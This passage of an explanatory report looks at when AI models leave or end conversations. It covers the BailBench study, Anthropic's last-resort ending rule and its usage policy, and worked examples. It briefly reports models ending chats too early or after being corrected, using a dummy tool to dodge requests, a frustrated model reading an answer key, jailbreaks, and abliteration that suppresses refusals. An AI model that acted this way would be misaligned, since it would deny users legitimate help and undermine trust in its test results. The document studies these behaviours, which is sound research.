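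A blank response could easily look like a technical fault and would need a notice explaining what had happened. Silence could be dangerous for someone in crisis, so a developer would need the same exception Anthropic makes for endings. For most other users, a mistaken silence would be easier to correct than a mistaken ending, because they could explain themselves to the model in their next message.

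## Do models leave in the same cases in which they refuse?

Models do not always leave in the same cases in which they refuse. In experiments, models have answered a request and still chosen to leave the conversation. They also seem to refuse much more often than they leave. It is harder to say how often they leave without refusing, because the figure changes with the model, the exit option and the way researchers count.

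If models left only in cases where they already refuse, developers could use a model's refusals to predict when it would use an exit tool. But if models also leave for other reasons, the tool will close some chats in which the user asked for nothing wrong.

Ensign and colleagues ran the main study of this question in 2025. They tested models with all three exit options (the tool, the fixed string and the inserted question) on both real chats and a set of prompts they prepared.

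### Real chats

The real chats came from two public collections. WildChat contains a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose users got free access in return for sharing their chats. ShareGPT contains about 95,000 transcripts from a site where people posted their ChatGPT conversations. To save money, the researchers used only a quarter of WildChat and ran only open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-2B and GLM-4-32B.

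The researchers replayed each chat one user message at a time. At each message, the model read the conversation so far, including GPT's original replies, then wrote its own reply and had a chance to leave. If the model left at any point, the researchers counted the whole chat as one it had left, since a real exit would have closed the chat there.

On this count, the models left between 0.28% and 32% of the chats. Longer chats raise the figure because they offer more chances to leave. A model with a 1% chance of leaving at each message would leave about 18% of 20-message chats.

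Ensign and colleagues think the range is too high, partly because of false exits. These made up 22% of the WildChat cases in which Qwen2.5-7B seemed to prefer leaving, but the researchers measured that share for only one model and one exit option. The other two options, the tool and the string, produce few such errors, so there is no good reason to apply the same correction to them.

The borrowed replies probably inflate the figure more. The researchers put GPT-3.5's or GPT-4's reply after each of their own prompts, asked the test model whether it wanted to leave, and compared the results with how often it left after its own reply. Models left more often after another model's reply, up to about four times as often.

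The researchers can't explain this. GPT-4 answered most of the prompts with the same one-line apology, and other models often chose to leave after reading it. But GPT-3.5's replies varied, and the other models also left more often after reading those. Imitation doesn't seem to be the whole explanation either, because both GPT models left much less often when the researchers tested them directly.

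With both corrections, Ensign and colleagues estimate that models would leave 0.06% to 7% of real chats. The top of the range can be checked by taking a quarter of 32%, which is 8%, and allowing for false exits, which lowers it to between 6% and 7%.

This is a rough estimate. The largest inflation they saw was fourfold, so dividing by four probably corrects too much for some models. They also measured the inflation on prompts that mostly ask for something harmful, where GPT-4 tended to apologise. Many of the GPT replies in WildChat answer ordinary questions, so the inflation there could be smaller.

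The chats that models left were also an odd sample. The researchers found 3,614 with sexual content, 622 about hypnosis and 728 about fish dying from farts, which probably all came from one user. After they set these aside, too few useful conversations remained to compare many models, so they built their own test set.

### BailBench

The researchers chose its contents by reviewing every case in which Qwen2.5-7B had chosen to leave a WildChat conversation, using the model's own notes about its reasons and software that grouped similar chats. Some reasons were predictable, such as harmful requests, abusive users and questions that could expose a company to legal trouble. More strangely, models left when a user gave them a nickname, insisted that the user was the assistant, asked for a scene about a six-month-old tuna sandwich, or pointed out a mistake.

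BailBench covers 163 such categories with ten prompts each, or 1,630 in total. The language model DeepSeek R1 drafted the prompts, and the researchers edited them by hand. They made the harmful prompts blatant so that a model could not interpret them charitably, and they concede that these prompts can seem "comically evil". Each model answered every prompt ten times under each exit option.

The median model left 1.7% of the time among OpenAI's models, 2.2% among Anthropic's and 3.9% among open models. Of the 1,630 prompts in the test, 1,460 are requests for harm, which developers generally train models to refuse, so a model that left whenever it refused would have left far more often. Models therefore seem to normally refuse without leaving, at least when the user has sent only one message.

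Ensign and colleagues also looked for prompts that would make a model refuse but stay in the conversation when it could leave. The most effective prompts involved immediate danger to other people, as when a user had planted a bomb in a crowded building and wanted help hiding the evidence. Ensign and colleagues suggest that the model stays because it might still talk the user out of it.

### Leaving without refusing

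The reverse case, in which a model leaves without having refused, is the better test of whether the two behaviours differ. Ensign and colleagues looked for it in four settings.

| Test | Models | Left without refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Real chats | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-2B, GLM-4-32B | 0–13% of chats |
| BailBench | Most models | Under 2% |
| BailBench | Hermes-3-Llama-3.2-3B | Up to 35% |
| BailBench after a jailbreak | Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B | Up to 34%, against 0–2% without the jailbreak |
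| BailBench with refusal removed | Three altered versions of Qwen3-8B | Up to 31%, against 3% before |

The 13% for real chats probably needs the same corrections as the 32%, because both figures come from the same replayed conversations. Applying both corrections in full would lower it to between 2% and 3%. False exits are a particular problem here, because a model that translates the inserted question along with the user's letter has complied with the request but appears to want to leave. Any such errors that the researchers did not filter out would count as exits without a refusal.

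A high exit rate can mean very little, as with the small open model Hermes-3-Llama-3.2-3B. Ensign and colleagues gave it 59 prompts that offered no reason to leave. It left 59% of the time when the inserted question listed leaving first, and 11% when it listed continuing first. A larger Hermes model with the same post-training data behaved normally, and the researchers suspect that something damaged the small one during training.

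The researchers sent each model a known jailbreak prompt, obtained a reply that complied with it, and placed this exchange before every BailBench prompt. The models then refused less often but tended to leave more often. In some of these tests, the model did what the user asked and also left the conversation.

The model may be leaving because of the jailbreak itself. Jailbreaks were among the things that made Qwen leave in the real chats, and in this experiment the jailbreak stays in the transcript throughout. A model might answer the request about a scam but leave because of the strange instructions above it. The experiment can't separate the effect of the jailbreak from the effect of the request.

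Suppressing refusal in the model itself avoids this problem, because the transcript stays the same. Other developers had already done this to Qwen3-8B by finding a pattern in its internal activity that goes with refusing and editing the model to suppress that pattern, a method known as "abliteration". Ensign and colleagues tested three of these edited models. All three refused less, and with some exit options the rate of exits without a refusal rose from 3% to as much as 31%.

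Under the inserted question, though, two of the three altered models left less often than the original. Ensign and colleagues suggest that the examples people use to find the refusal pattern also include many requests that would make a model leave, so the edit also makes the model leave less often. If that is right, refusing and leaving are separable but depend on some of the same mechanisms inside the model.

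As a control, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B a tool that only produced a random word, and the model started calling it to avoid answering awkward requests. A model might use an exit tool the same way, in which case some of its exits would be refusals in another form.

### Multiplying two rates

The figures for leaving without refusing are estimates, except those from the inserted question. With the inserted question, the model replies first and then answers the question, so researchers can see both whether it refused and whether it left. With a tool or string, the model may write only the exit command, so researchers can't tell whether it would have refused.

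Ensign and colleagues dealt with this by running each prompt without any exit option and measuring how often the model refused. They then combined this with how often it left when it had the option. If *r* is the share of runs in which the model refuses a prompt and *b* the share in which it leaves, their estimate for that prompt is:

*b* × (1 − *r*)

This is correct only if leaving and refusing are independent for that prompt, meaning that the model is no more likely to leave in the runs where it would have refused. But the purpose of the study was to find out whether the two are related.

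If a model refuses a prompt 50% of the time (*r*) and leaves 40% of the time (*b*), the formula gives 20%. The true figure is zero if the model leaves only when it would otherwise have refused, and 40% if it leaves only when it would otherwise have complied. In general, the true figure can range from *b* − *r* (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of *b* and 1 − *r*.

The assumption matters much less when a model almost always or almost never refuses a prompt. If a jailbreak cuts refusals to 5% and the model leaves in 35% of runs, the true rate of leaving without refusing must be between 30% and 35%, however leaving and refusing are related. The high figures for jailbroken and altered models are therefore fairly safe from this objection where refusals fell close to zero, but some of the jailbreaks reduced refusals much less.

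Ensign and colleagues also calculated the rate of leaving without refusing for each prompt before averaging, which avoids a worse error. For example, a benchmark might have one prompt that the model always refuses, leaving the conversation 40% of the time, and another that it always answers without ever leaving. The model never leaves without refusing, but multiplying the overall averages (50% for not refusing and 20% for leaving) would give a rate of 10%.

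The method still assumes that offering an exit does not change how often a model refuses, which the random-word experiment gives some reason to doubt. It also assumes that the classifier labelled refusals correctly. If the classifier missed an unannounced refusal, the estimate would count it as compliance.

The researchers also compared models by plotting each one's exit rate on BailBench against its refusal rate, and found no clear pattern. Neither Kendall's τ, which tests whether two rankings agree, nor distance correlation, which can also detect curved relationships, gave a significant result. These results are not evidence that the two rates are unrelated.

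Even a clear result from comparing rates across models would not have shown whether models leave in the same cases in which they refuse. Two models could have the same refusal rate and the same exit rate while one leaves exactly where it refuses and the other leaves only where it doesn't refuse. It would be better to compare refusals and exits on each prompt within a single model. Ensign and colleagues have published their BailBench outputs, so other researchers could do this.

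### A choice with no consequences

Leaving had no negative consequences in any of these tests, and the instructions told the models so. At least one model, Qwen3-8B, took this into account, often reasoning along the lines of "No need to worry about affecting the current interaction since it's just a check." It might behave differently if it were told that leaving would lock the user out of a half-finished essay.

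Qwen2.5-7B did not always use the exit tool correctly. In one case it called the tool 13 times, wrote that none of the calls had worked, and then produced the story the user had asked for. A real tool would have closed the chat on the first call, before the model wrote the story.

In a forum post about the study, Ensign and colleagues explained that they had expected a model's preference for leaving to be deeply held, because it often concerns harm, and therefore to stay the same across exit methods. Instead, the prompts a model left varied with the method. Changing the wording within one method mostly changed how often models left, not which kinds of prompt they left.

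Ensign and colleagues do not think this makes the preferences unimportant, since people's preferences also shift with the wording of a question. That is a fair reply about welfare, but the shifts still limit what anyone can conclude about refusals. If the set of prompts a model leaves changes with the exit option, its overlap with the set the model refuses must also change, so no single figure can describe the relationship.

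### When nothing needs refusing

Some exits have little to do with what the user asked for. Ensign and colleagues describe cases in which Qwen2.5-7B had nothing to refuse but left after a user correctly pointed out an error. The model said it could no longer trust itself to give accurate information. This would be very frustrating in a real product, and the researchers count it among the exits developers should discourage.

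Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*. They use "functional welfare" for welfare-like behaviours that vary with a model's sense of how well it is doing at its goals, without claiming that the model feels anything. Rejecting the answers of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, was enough to increase its signs of frustration. It also became more likely to break rules, and read an answer key 38 percentage points more often.

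On this account, a run of failures could make a model more likely to leave even if every request was harmless. Jhaveri and colleagues also cite an earlier finding by Ren and colleagues that models tend to keep good conversations open, but the main results from Jhaveri's group concern frustration and rule-breaking. We can only guess whether the rejected Gemma would also have left more often, though researchers could easily test it.

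### Persistent and abusive users

BailBench doesn't cover the users Anthropic built its ending tool for. Every prompt is a single message, so the benchmark has no extended roleplay, sustained abuse or users who keep repeating a refused request. It also has no jailbreaks, which the researchers added separately. Apart from the replayed chats, none of their tests went beyond two or three user messages.

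Any study that uses the benchmark has the same gap. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four open models to be cautious with money and other resources, and used BailBench to check whether the training changed the models' willingness to leave. The only side effect they describe as consistent across all four models was a stronger preference for immediate reward. But BailBench would not detect it if training made a model much quicker to leave a difficult user at the tenth message.

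Anthropic's own experiment with Claude Opus 4 is closer to the intended use. The model's system card, which reports on its pre-release testing, describes 850 simulated users in 18 categories. Some behaved like ordinary users and others were meant to cause trouble. A Claude-based agent played each user, and Opus 4 could end the chat at any time. Anthropic counted the chats that Opus 4 ended before the seventh turn.

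Opus 4 most often ended chats that involved harmful content, privacy violations or sexual requests. It was least likely to end those about coding, legal advice or explaining a concept. These two groups look a lot like what Claude refuses and what it answers. But Anthropic compared whole categories, so the results can't show whether Opus 4 refused a particular request before leaving, or how often it refused without leaving.

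The sample conversation in the card contains no refusal. The simulated user first asks why Claude gave such a stupid answer, although Claude has not yet given one. Opus 4 apologises and asks what the question was, and the user insults it again. Opus 4 then offers to start fresh, but in the same message it says that continuing like this would not be productive and ends the chat, so the user cannot accept the offer. Under the last-resort rule that Anthropic later gave Claude, this would have been much too early.

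The seven-turn limit also means the experiment misses later endings. Anthropic chose it because two copies of Opus 4, talking to each other with the option to leave, ended their conversation after seven turns on average. A model that refused patiently ten times and then left, as Anthropic now wants, would appear never to have left.

Those conversations between two copies are an example of leaving without refusing. The models mostly discussed consciousness and thanked each other, then brought the conversation to a natural close. Nobody had asked for anything objectionable. A model can also leave because the conversation is finished.

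Conversations from real use suggest that models go from refusing to leaving when users persist. Anthropic screened 250,000 conversations from early testing of an Opus 4 snapshot and found signs of apparent distress in 1,382 (0.55%). The most common cause was repeated requests for harmful or graphic content, and the model seemed to move from ordinary refusals to expressions of distress when users persisted. This fits Anthropic's report that exits in the simulated chats mostly followed repeated refusals. A model may therefore refuse a request at first and leave only after the user repeats it, which a single-message test can't show.

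Technical failure was another common source of apparent distress, often when the user was also frustrated. These cases resemble those in which Qwen left after being corrected, and a count of refusals would not include them either.

Anthropic also asks its models about their preferences. *Fable and Mythos Model Welfare*, a commentary on the company's 2026 assessment of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, notes that Mythos 5 said it wanted to be able to end interactions with abusive users, and that it already can. We can't tell from an interview answer like this at which message the model would leave, or whether it would refuse first.

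### Announced exits under abuse

The abuse experiment by Guey and colleagues covers what BailBench lacks. Its tasks were harmless, so the models had nothing harmful to refuse. They also had no exit tool, so they could only announce that they were leaving. They made 66 unconditional announcements, 62 at the fifth and last turn and the other four at the fourth.

Insults seem to matter more than frustration. In a smaller comparison, the user stayed frustrated for all five turns without attacking the model personally. On the tasks shared by both conditions, models announced an exit in one of 64 conversations with a frustrated user and 11 of 96 with an abusive one. The two scripts differed in several other ways, so this is only weak evidence that abuse alone can lead some models to leave a task they would otherwise do.

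The ranking of the models depends heavily on what counts as leaving. If only statements that ended the conversation for good count, Claude Fable 5 never left and ties for last, while Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks first. But in 42 of its 48 abusive conversations, Fable 5 stepped back in a milder way, for instance by pausing while offering to help later. Counting both kinds puts Fable 5 first, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The milder category is less reliable, though, because human coders agreed with the automated labels less often there.

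In the system card's example, Opus 4, which had an exit tool, ended a conversation with an abusive simulated user after two messages. Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such tool, never declared a conversation over, even after five messages. Anthropic may have trained the newer models to be more patient, or a model without the tool may be less likely to say it is leaving. To find out, researchers would need to run the same abusive script on the same model with and without the tool.

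## What must happen before a chat may be ended?

Under the rule Anthropic published in August 2025, Claude may end a chat if the user explicitly asks it to. Otherwise it may do so only as a last resort, when several attempts at redirection have failed and "hope of a productive interaction has been exhausted". During pre-release testing, Claude Opus 4 ended a chat after a simulated user sent it two hostile messages. The rule would have required it to continue.

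### Failed redirections and lost hope

On a strict reading, a flat refusal doesn't count as a redirection. If a user asks five times for a forged invoice and Claude only answers each time that it can't help, the user hasn't turned down any alternative. Claude would first have to suggest one, such as a template for a genuine invoice, and see the user ignore it. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* describes the feature as starting after several refusals, which is a looser standard.

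Losing hope of a productive conversation is a separate condition from failed redirection because it concerns what the user will do next. Someone might ignore four attempts at redirection and then ask how companies detect forged invoices. Claude can answer that question, so it should stay. Conversely, a first message may be so vicious that nothing good seems likely to follow, but Claude still has to reply because it hasn't yet tried to redirect the user.

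Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts are required. It expects that the vast majority of users will never notice the feature, even when they discuss highly controversial issues with Claude. Someone could argue about abortion or a war for a hundred messages without meeting either condition. Whatever the user has done, Claude must stay in the chat if they might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

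### The warning and the confirmation

Claude also receives instructions with the ending tool. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its apps but leaves out the tool definitions, so outsiders have to reconstruct them by questioning Claude, which may refuse or make something up. The reported instructions are stricter than the public rule. They require Claude to try many times to redirect the conversation and to warn the user explicitly before ending it. They tell Claude to ask for confirmation only if the user requested the ending.

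Anthropic's August 2025 announcement doesn't mention a warning, so the evidence for that step is weaker than for the others. A warning would still make sense, because it tells users who didn't realise they had gone too far what they need to change. It also helps Claude judge whether a user will change course, since someone who carries on after a warning is much less likely to.

The warning delays the ending by at least one message. Suppose Claude has to make *n* redirections, see them all fail, and then give a warning in a separate reply. The warning comes in reply to message *n* + 1, so Claude can end the chat at message *n* + 2 at the earliest. That is the fourth message if two redirections are enough, or the seventh if "many" means five. Claude could end the chat one message earlier by putting the warning in the same reply as the last redirection.

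In Anthropic's published demonstration, Claude uses its tool for ending chats only after the user confirms that they want to close the chat permanently. This protects someone who types "let's stop here" but only means that they are going to lunch. An abusive user would likely refuse, so requiring their confirmation would make the tool useless against abuse.

Claude has to work out from the transcript whether these steps have happened, and it may not have written the earlier replies. As Anthropic explains in the system prompt for Claude Fable 5, people can switch models in the middle of a conversation. A model could therefore end a chat based on another model's redirections and warning. That seems acceptable, because the user has had the same chances either way. If Claude is working from a summary of a long chat and the summary omits the warning, it should probably warn the user again.

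### Harmful requests and abuse

The last-resort rule covers users who keep asking for something harmful or are abusive towards Claude. Anthropic had reason to group the two, since Opus 4 mostly tried to leave when users persisted in either. Anthropic's examples of harmful requests are extreme: sexual content involving minors, and information that would enable large-scale violence or terrorism.

Anthropic hasn't defined persistence for either group. The table gives what seems the most natural reading.

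| | Harmful requests | Abuse of the model |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wants | Something Claude won't produce | Often nothing, or help with a harmless task |
| What Claude can offer | A safe version of the request, or a related topic | To start or continue a task without the insults |
| What counts as persisting | Asking again for the same thing, including in new wording or smaller pieces | Continuing the attacks after Claude has objected |
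| Where Anthropic's usage policy prohibits it | Rules on particular harms, such as weapons, and on attempts to get round safeguards | A clause in force since 12 November 2026 |

Even when a harmful request is serious from the first message, Claude must still make its attempts to redirect the user before ending the chat, since a refusal is enough to withhold a bomb recipe. Abuse usually becomes serious only through repetition. Calling Claude an idiot once is rude, but such rudeness becomes sustained abuse only after many more messages.

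Repeated requests and abuse can also overlap. A user may respond to a refusal with insults, and it would be a mistake to treat that one angry reply as both. If the user then drops the request and only complains about the refusal, Claude can explain its decision again or move on to something else.

### How Claude's instructions changed

Anthropic has changed its instructions on hostile users several times since it released the tool for ending chats. In the October 2025 system prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Anthropic instructed the models to respond normally to rude users and point them to the thumbs-down button. These prompts did not mention ending a chat.

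In November, Anthropic included a firmer line in the prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 and added it to the prompts for the two smaller models (Willison, 2025). Under this line, Claude doesn't need to apologise when a user is unnecessarily rude or insulting, and can "insist on kindness and dignity". The change let Claude object to a frustrated user's tone but gave it no new permission to end the chat.

The prompt for Claude Fable 5 went further. In the passage Willison quotes, Claude stays polite if someone becomes "abusive or unkind" during a conversation, and "can use the end_conversation tool". Taken alone, "unkind" is a much lower bar than the extreme cases in Anthropic's public rule, and many users would meet it. Presumably the instructions that came with the tool still applied, so Claude would have had to redirect and warn the user first.

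Willison reports that this passage is missing from the September 2026 prompt for Fable 5.1. Claude could still end chats, because a month later Anthropic was still describing this ability as the main way to deal with abusive users. The company may have decided that the instructions belonged in the tool's own description, but this is a guess.

### The October 2026 rule against cruelty

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced a new version of its usage policy, under which users may not "engage in sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the revision as a clarification of existing rules, prompted partly by the longer and more independent work Claude now does. The rule on abuse is one of the few additions.

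Anthropic placed the new clause in a section on cruel and psychologically harmful conduct. Nearly everything else in that section protects people, including its bans on harassment, promoting suicide, and sharing intimate images without consent.

The usage policy covers users' conduct and the last-resort rule covers Claude's, so a user's breach of the policy does not by itself determine whether Claude may end the chat. A user could break the policy in a chat that Claude never closes, and Claude can close a chat at the user's request even if the user has done nothing wrong.

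Anthropic, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?*, says the rule is only for extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel to its models "with no discernible purpose". The rule does not cover common forms of frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, or model testing and research.

Most of these exclusions follow from the word "needless". A frustrated user wants the task done, and someone who pushes back wants a different answer. A novelist might need a scene in which a character torments a robot. In each case the hostility has some purpose, even if the user could have been more polite. The word "sustained" excludes a single outburst, even one without a purpose.

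Claude may find it difficult to apply the word "discernible". It sees only the transcript and whatever memory adds, so it can't recognise a purpose the user hasn't mentioned. A playwright who starts shouting at Claude in a character's voice, without saying so, looks the same as someone who is just shouting. Claude could often settle the question by asking what the user is doing.

The exclusion for testing applies only to the rule on abuse. The usage policy separately prohibits jailbreaks without Anthropic's prior authorisation. A researcher could therefore repeatedly insult Claude to see whether its answers get worse, but could not rely on the exclusion to try to extract instructions for a nerve agent.

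Ending the chat is still the main way to enforce the policy, and Claude could already end the worst of these chats before October. So little changes in practice for someone using Claude's own apps, though their behaviour now also breaches the policy.

Press coverage was often more dramatic than the rule. Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* objects that the company can't say whether Claude is a person but will enforce politeness on its behalf. Anthropic acknowledges the uncertainty, but the charge about politeness is mistaken, because the exclusions protect impolite users who want something from Claude.

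Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has a different objection to Anthropic's approach. According to CBS News, he argued in a September 2026 essay that the company is in effect training Claude to think it may be conscious and entitled to rights. He believes a system convinced of this may be impossible to control.

If Suleyman is right, the clause in the usage policy probably matters less than what Anthropic writes for Claude to read. The November 2025 prompt described Claude as "deserving of respectful engagement". A developer who shared his concern could still tell a model to end unproductive conversations, without making any claim about what the model deserves.

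The boundaries remain vague in any case. CBS News asked Anthropic what counts as "abusive" or "cruel", and the company did not immediately respond.

### What people have seen Claude do

There is little public evidence of how Claude applies the rule. Anthropic described the feature as an ongoing experiment in August 2025, but it doesn't appear to have published how many chats Claude has ended or how many of those endings users reported as mistakes.

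The Decoder's reporter tried to trigger the feature that month, but Claude "just kept chatting." This is roughly what we would expect from the last-resort rule, since a reporter testing a new feature is hardly an extreme case. Users of Bing Chat, by contrast, complained that it ended conversations too readily.

We can't learn much more than that from one attempt. Claude may have been patiently following its instructions, or it may have been unwilling to use the tool under any circumstances. To find out which, someone would have to continue the chat through repeated redirections and a clear warning, then see whether Claude ended it.

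Tom's Guide reports that a third of users in one panel had sent an AI assistant at least one swear word, insult or slur. The finding comes from Searchable, a company that studies visibility in AI answers. It analyzed more than 8 million messages that Americans who had opted in to the panel sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026.

We can infer very little from that figure about how many people might have a chat ended. One swear word in a year puts someone in the group. The most common triggers for the derogatory messages were a chatbot not following instructions (19%), giving a wrong answer (18%) and misunderstanding the request (15%), so about half came from users with an ordinary reason to be annoyed. People who volunteer for such a panel may also differ from other users.

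Claude won't necessarily follow the rule as written. In *Claude's constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, the company concedes that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not always match these ideals. It promises to be open about the differences, for example in its system cards. The most useful figure for the ending tool would be how often Claude closes a chat without first redirecting and warning the user.

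### An angry customer

Three invented chats show how the conditions work together. In the first, a café owner called Hanna asks Claude for a spreadsheet formula that divides the week's tips by hours worked. The formula returns an error, and in her second message she calls Claude useless. Her request is reasonable, so Claude has nothing to redirect and corrects the formula.

The new version of the formula counts one waiter twice. Hanna's third message is mostly capital letters and swearing. Claude should admit the mistake and can ask her to drop the insults, but she obviously still wants the formula. Anthropic excluded this sort of frustration from its rule on cruelty.

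In her fourth message she pastes the wrong total and adds another insult. She has now been hostile in three messages in a row, one more than the simulated user whose chat Opus 4 ended. But even a warning would be premature, because no redirection has failed and a correct formula would probably solve the whole problem.

Suppose a user working on a spreadsheet with Claude writes "Forget it, we're done" in her fifth message. She hasn't explicitly asked to close the chat, and she may soon come back with another spreadsheet, so Claude can reply briefly and leave the chat open. If she had written "close this chat", Claude would first have to explain that this would lock the thread and ask whether she was sure.

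### A repeated weapons request

A user called Martin asks how to build a pipe bomb. Claude declines and offers to explain how police investigate bombings. Martin replies that he is writing a thriller, so Claude offers to write the scene without working instructions. In his third message, Martin complains that readers will notice if the quantities are missing. Claude declines again and suggests telling the scene from the point of view of a neighbour who hears something odd through the wall.

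Martin's fourth message is a jailbreak, a block of text written to make Claude ignore its rules and give the quantities. He has now ignored three alternatives, which counts as "multiple", though perhaps not "many". Claude repeats its offer to write the scene and warns him that it may end the chat if he keeps asking for the instructions.

If he asks for the quantities again in his fifth message, Claude may end the chat. It doesn't have to, since the rule only permits this and another refusal would also withhold the recipe. If he instead asks how long a forensic laboratory takes to examine a device, Claude should answer. A thriller writer might need to know that, so there is still some hope of a productive conversation.

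If Martin gets his answer, spends four more messages on the plot, and then asks for the quantities in the tenth, Anthropic's published rule doesn't settle whether the earlier warning still stands. Claude can see that warning in the transcript, but the useful messages in between suggest that the conversation was worth continuing. Because ending a chat is meant to be a last resort, redirecting Martin and warning him again would fit better than ending it immediately.

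Writing a thriller doesn't exempt Martin from any of this, because Anthropic's exclusion for dark creative themes concerns cruelty towards the model, and he is asking for working instructions. A classifier might also have stopped his first message before Claude could redirect him. If Martin mentioned someone he planned to hurt, Claude would have to keep the chat open because of the exception for imminent risk.

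### Pointless cruelty

Neil opens a chat by telling Claude that it is worthless and describing how he would like to see it deleted. He doesn't ask for anything. Claude replies politely and asks whether he wants help with something. In his second message, Neil orders Claude to beg for its life.

At this point, Claude can't tell what Neil is doing. He might be drafting a play about a cruel master, or testing how the model responds to threats. Claude declines to beg, asks what he is doing, and offers to help with a story. If Neil is writing a play, Claude can write the begging scene for one of the characters, and the chat becomes ordinary creative work.

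Neil answers that there is no play and that he just enjoys this. If enjoyment counted as a purpose, the rule would hardly ever apply, because most people who are cruel for no other reason presumably get something out of it. Claude again offers to do something else. When Neil ignores this and describes the deletion again in his fourth message, Claude warns him that it will end the chat if he continues.

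Neil continues, so Claude may end the chat at his fifth message. Hanna had also reached her fifth message and may well have sworn more than he did, but she had a task that Claude could finish. Neil had turned down every alternative and said he had no other purpose.

The case would be harder if Neil had responded to the warning by claiming to be a researcher. Claude couldn't check this, and the timing would be suspicious. Ending the chat might cut off a genuine test, and Anthropic says its rule on cruelty doesn't cover genuine tests. But if Claude took his word for it, anyone could avoid an ending by saying the same thing. Claude could ask what he is testing and offer to help with the study, and would probably learn more from his reply than from the claim.

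## Where should the line lie between redirecting again and ending?

By his fifth message, Neil had turned down every alternative and ignored a warning, so Claude was free to end the chat. It could also have waited longer, because Anthropic's published rules don't specify the exact timing.

An assistant can err by ending a chat that was about to improve or by continuing one that never will. Where the line should lie depends on how likely and how bad each mistake is. The short calculation below illustrates this. Its numbers are invented unless a source is given, because nobody has published measurements of these quantities for a real assistant.

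### A threshold for ending

Suppose a user has just sent another insult, or asked yet again for something the model won't produce. The model can redirect once more or end the chat. Three quantities matter:

- *p* is the chance that the chat turns productive if the model redirects again.
- *L* is the loss from ending a chat that would have turned productive.
- *c* is the cost of continuing a chat that does not.

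If the model ends the chat, its expected cost is *p* × *L*. If it continues, its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *c*. Ending is the better choice when the first is smaller than the second, which works out as:

*p* < *c* / (*c* + *L*)

Suppose a wrongful ending is 50 times as bad as one more wasted reply, so *L* = 50 and *c* = 1. The threshold is then 1/51, so the model should keep redirecting as long as the chance that it will work is above about 2%. This is a last-resort rule that replaces Anthropic's phrase about exhausted hope with a number.

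Each failed redirection lowers *p*, the chance that the next one works. Suppose 60 of 100 hostile users would eventually accept an alternative, and each redirection wins over half of those who remain persuadable. The first redirection works on 30 of the 100. Of the 70 left, only 30 are persuadable, so the second works on 15, or 21%. The chance falls to 14%, 8%, 4%, 2.2% and 1.1% for the next five. Under these assumptions, the model should end the chat after six failed redirections, when the chance of success first drops below 2%.

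The table shows how much the answer changes with *L*, keeping *c* at 1 and using the same 100 users.

| Loss from a wrongful ending (*L*) | A chat that might fit | End when *p* is below | Failed redirections before ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | One short question, easily retyped | 91% | None |
| 5 | An hour's work, mostly recoverable | 17% | 2 |
| 50 | Weeks of work that would be hard to rebuild | 2% | 6 |
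| 5,000 | A person who may be in danger | 0.02% | 12 |

The last row does not justify ending a conversation with a suicidal person after twelve attempts to redirect it. As *L* grows, the threshold approaches zero, and at some point a flat ban on ending is simpler and safer than a calculation. Anthropic's exception for users at imminent risk is such a ban.

At the other end of the table, users can restart easily, so waiting longer before ending the conversation has little benefit. Anthropic has lowered *L* by letting users open a new chat immediately and branch from an earlier message in the closed one. This weakens the case for waiting as long as Anthropic's rule requires.

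An assistant should not be too quick to end a conversation, because the user may not know that they can edit an old message, or may feel accused and leave. Ensign and colleagues also list interrupting long or especially valuable conversations as a risk of giving models a way to exit.

Abusive users can also easily start a new chat. If half of them carry on there, ending the old chat spares the model only half the burden of continuing, so *c* should be 0.5. With *L* = 5, the threshold falls from 17% to 9%, and the model should wait for a third failed redirection before ending the chat.

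### What does another reply cost?

Computing is the smallest part of *c*. A larger part may be the risk that the model eventually gives in to a harmful request, since safeguards tend to weaken in long chats.

The model might also become hostile. Vittorio Tantucci and Jonathan Culpeper of Lancaster University studied how ChatGPT responded to impolite users. Tantucci told Euronews (2026) that "when humans escalate, AI, we found, can escalate too", overriding the safeguards meant to prevent it. ChatGPT was still less impolite than the humans overall, and it often used sarcasm to deflect an argument. OpenAI said the conversations came from GPT-4o, which it has since withdrawn, and that its newer systems were more reliable in long conversations. So this part of *c* may be smaller now.

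The most disputed part of this calculation is harm to the model. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that abuse harms the model, and that if it does, one more abusive message is as bad as 100 wasted replies. The expected loss from continuing then rises from 1 wasted reply to 11. With *L* = 50, the threshold becomes 18%, and the model should end the chat after two failed redirections instead of six. Someone who is sure that models can't be harmed would stay at six.

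This kind of reasoning is easy to abuse, because anyone can justify closing the chat at the first hostile message by imagining a large enough harm. For example, a 1% chance of a harm as bad as 10,000 wasted replies gives an expected loss of 101 replies and a threshold of 67%, which is high enough to end the chat at that point. The result depends on the person's own estimates, and the calculation doesn't test whether those are right.

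Ensign and colleagues worry that telling a model to leave only as a last resort "may exclude important bail cases". They don't say which cases, but a vicious first message is plausibly one. Claude must still answer it with redirections, however high *c* is, whereas a rule that followed the formula would require fewer attempts as *c* rises.

The counterargument is that the model estimates *c* and *p* itself, and may do it badly. Requiring several attempts to redirect in every case protects users if the model overestimates how bad their chat is. How much protection they need depends on how rare abuse is.

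### Why rare abuse makes a single judgement unreliable

In a hypothetical million chats, 1 in 10,000 is abusive. Either the model itself or a separate classifier reads each chat once and decides whether to end it. It catches 90% of the abusive chats and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

Of 1,000,000 chats, 100 are abusive, and the judge ends 90 of them. It also wrongly ends 0.1% of the other 999,900, or about 1,000 chats. Only 90 of the 1,090 endings, or about 8%, are justified, even though the judge is right about 99.9% of ordinary chats.

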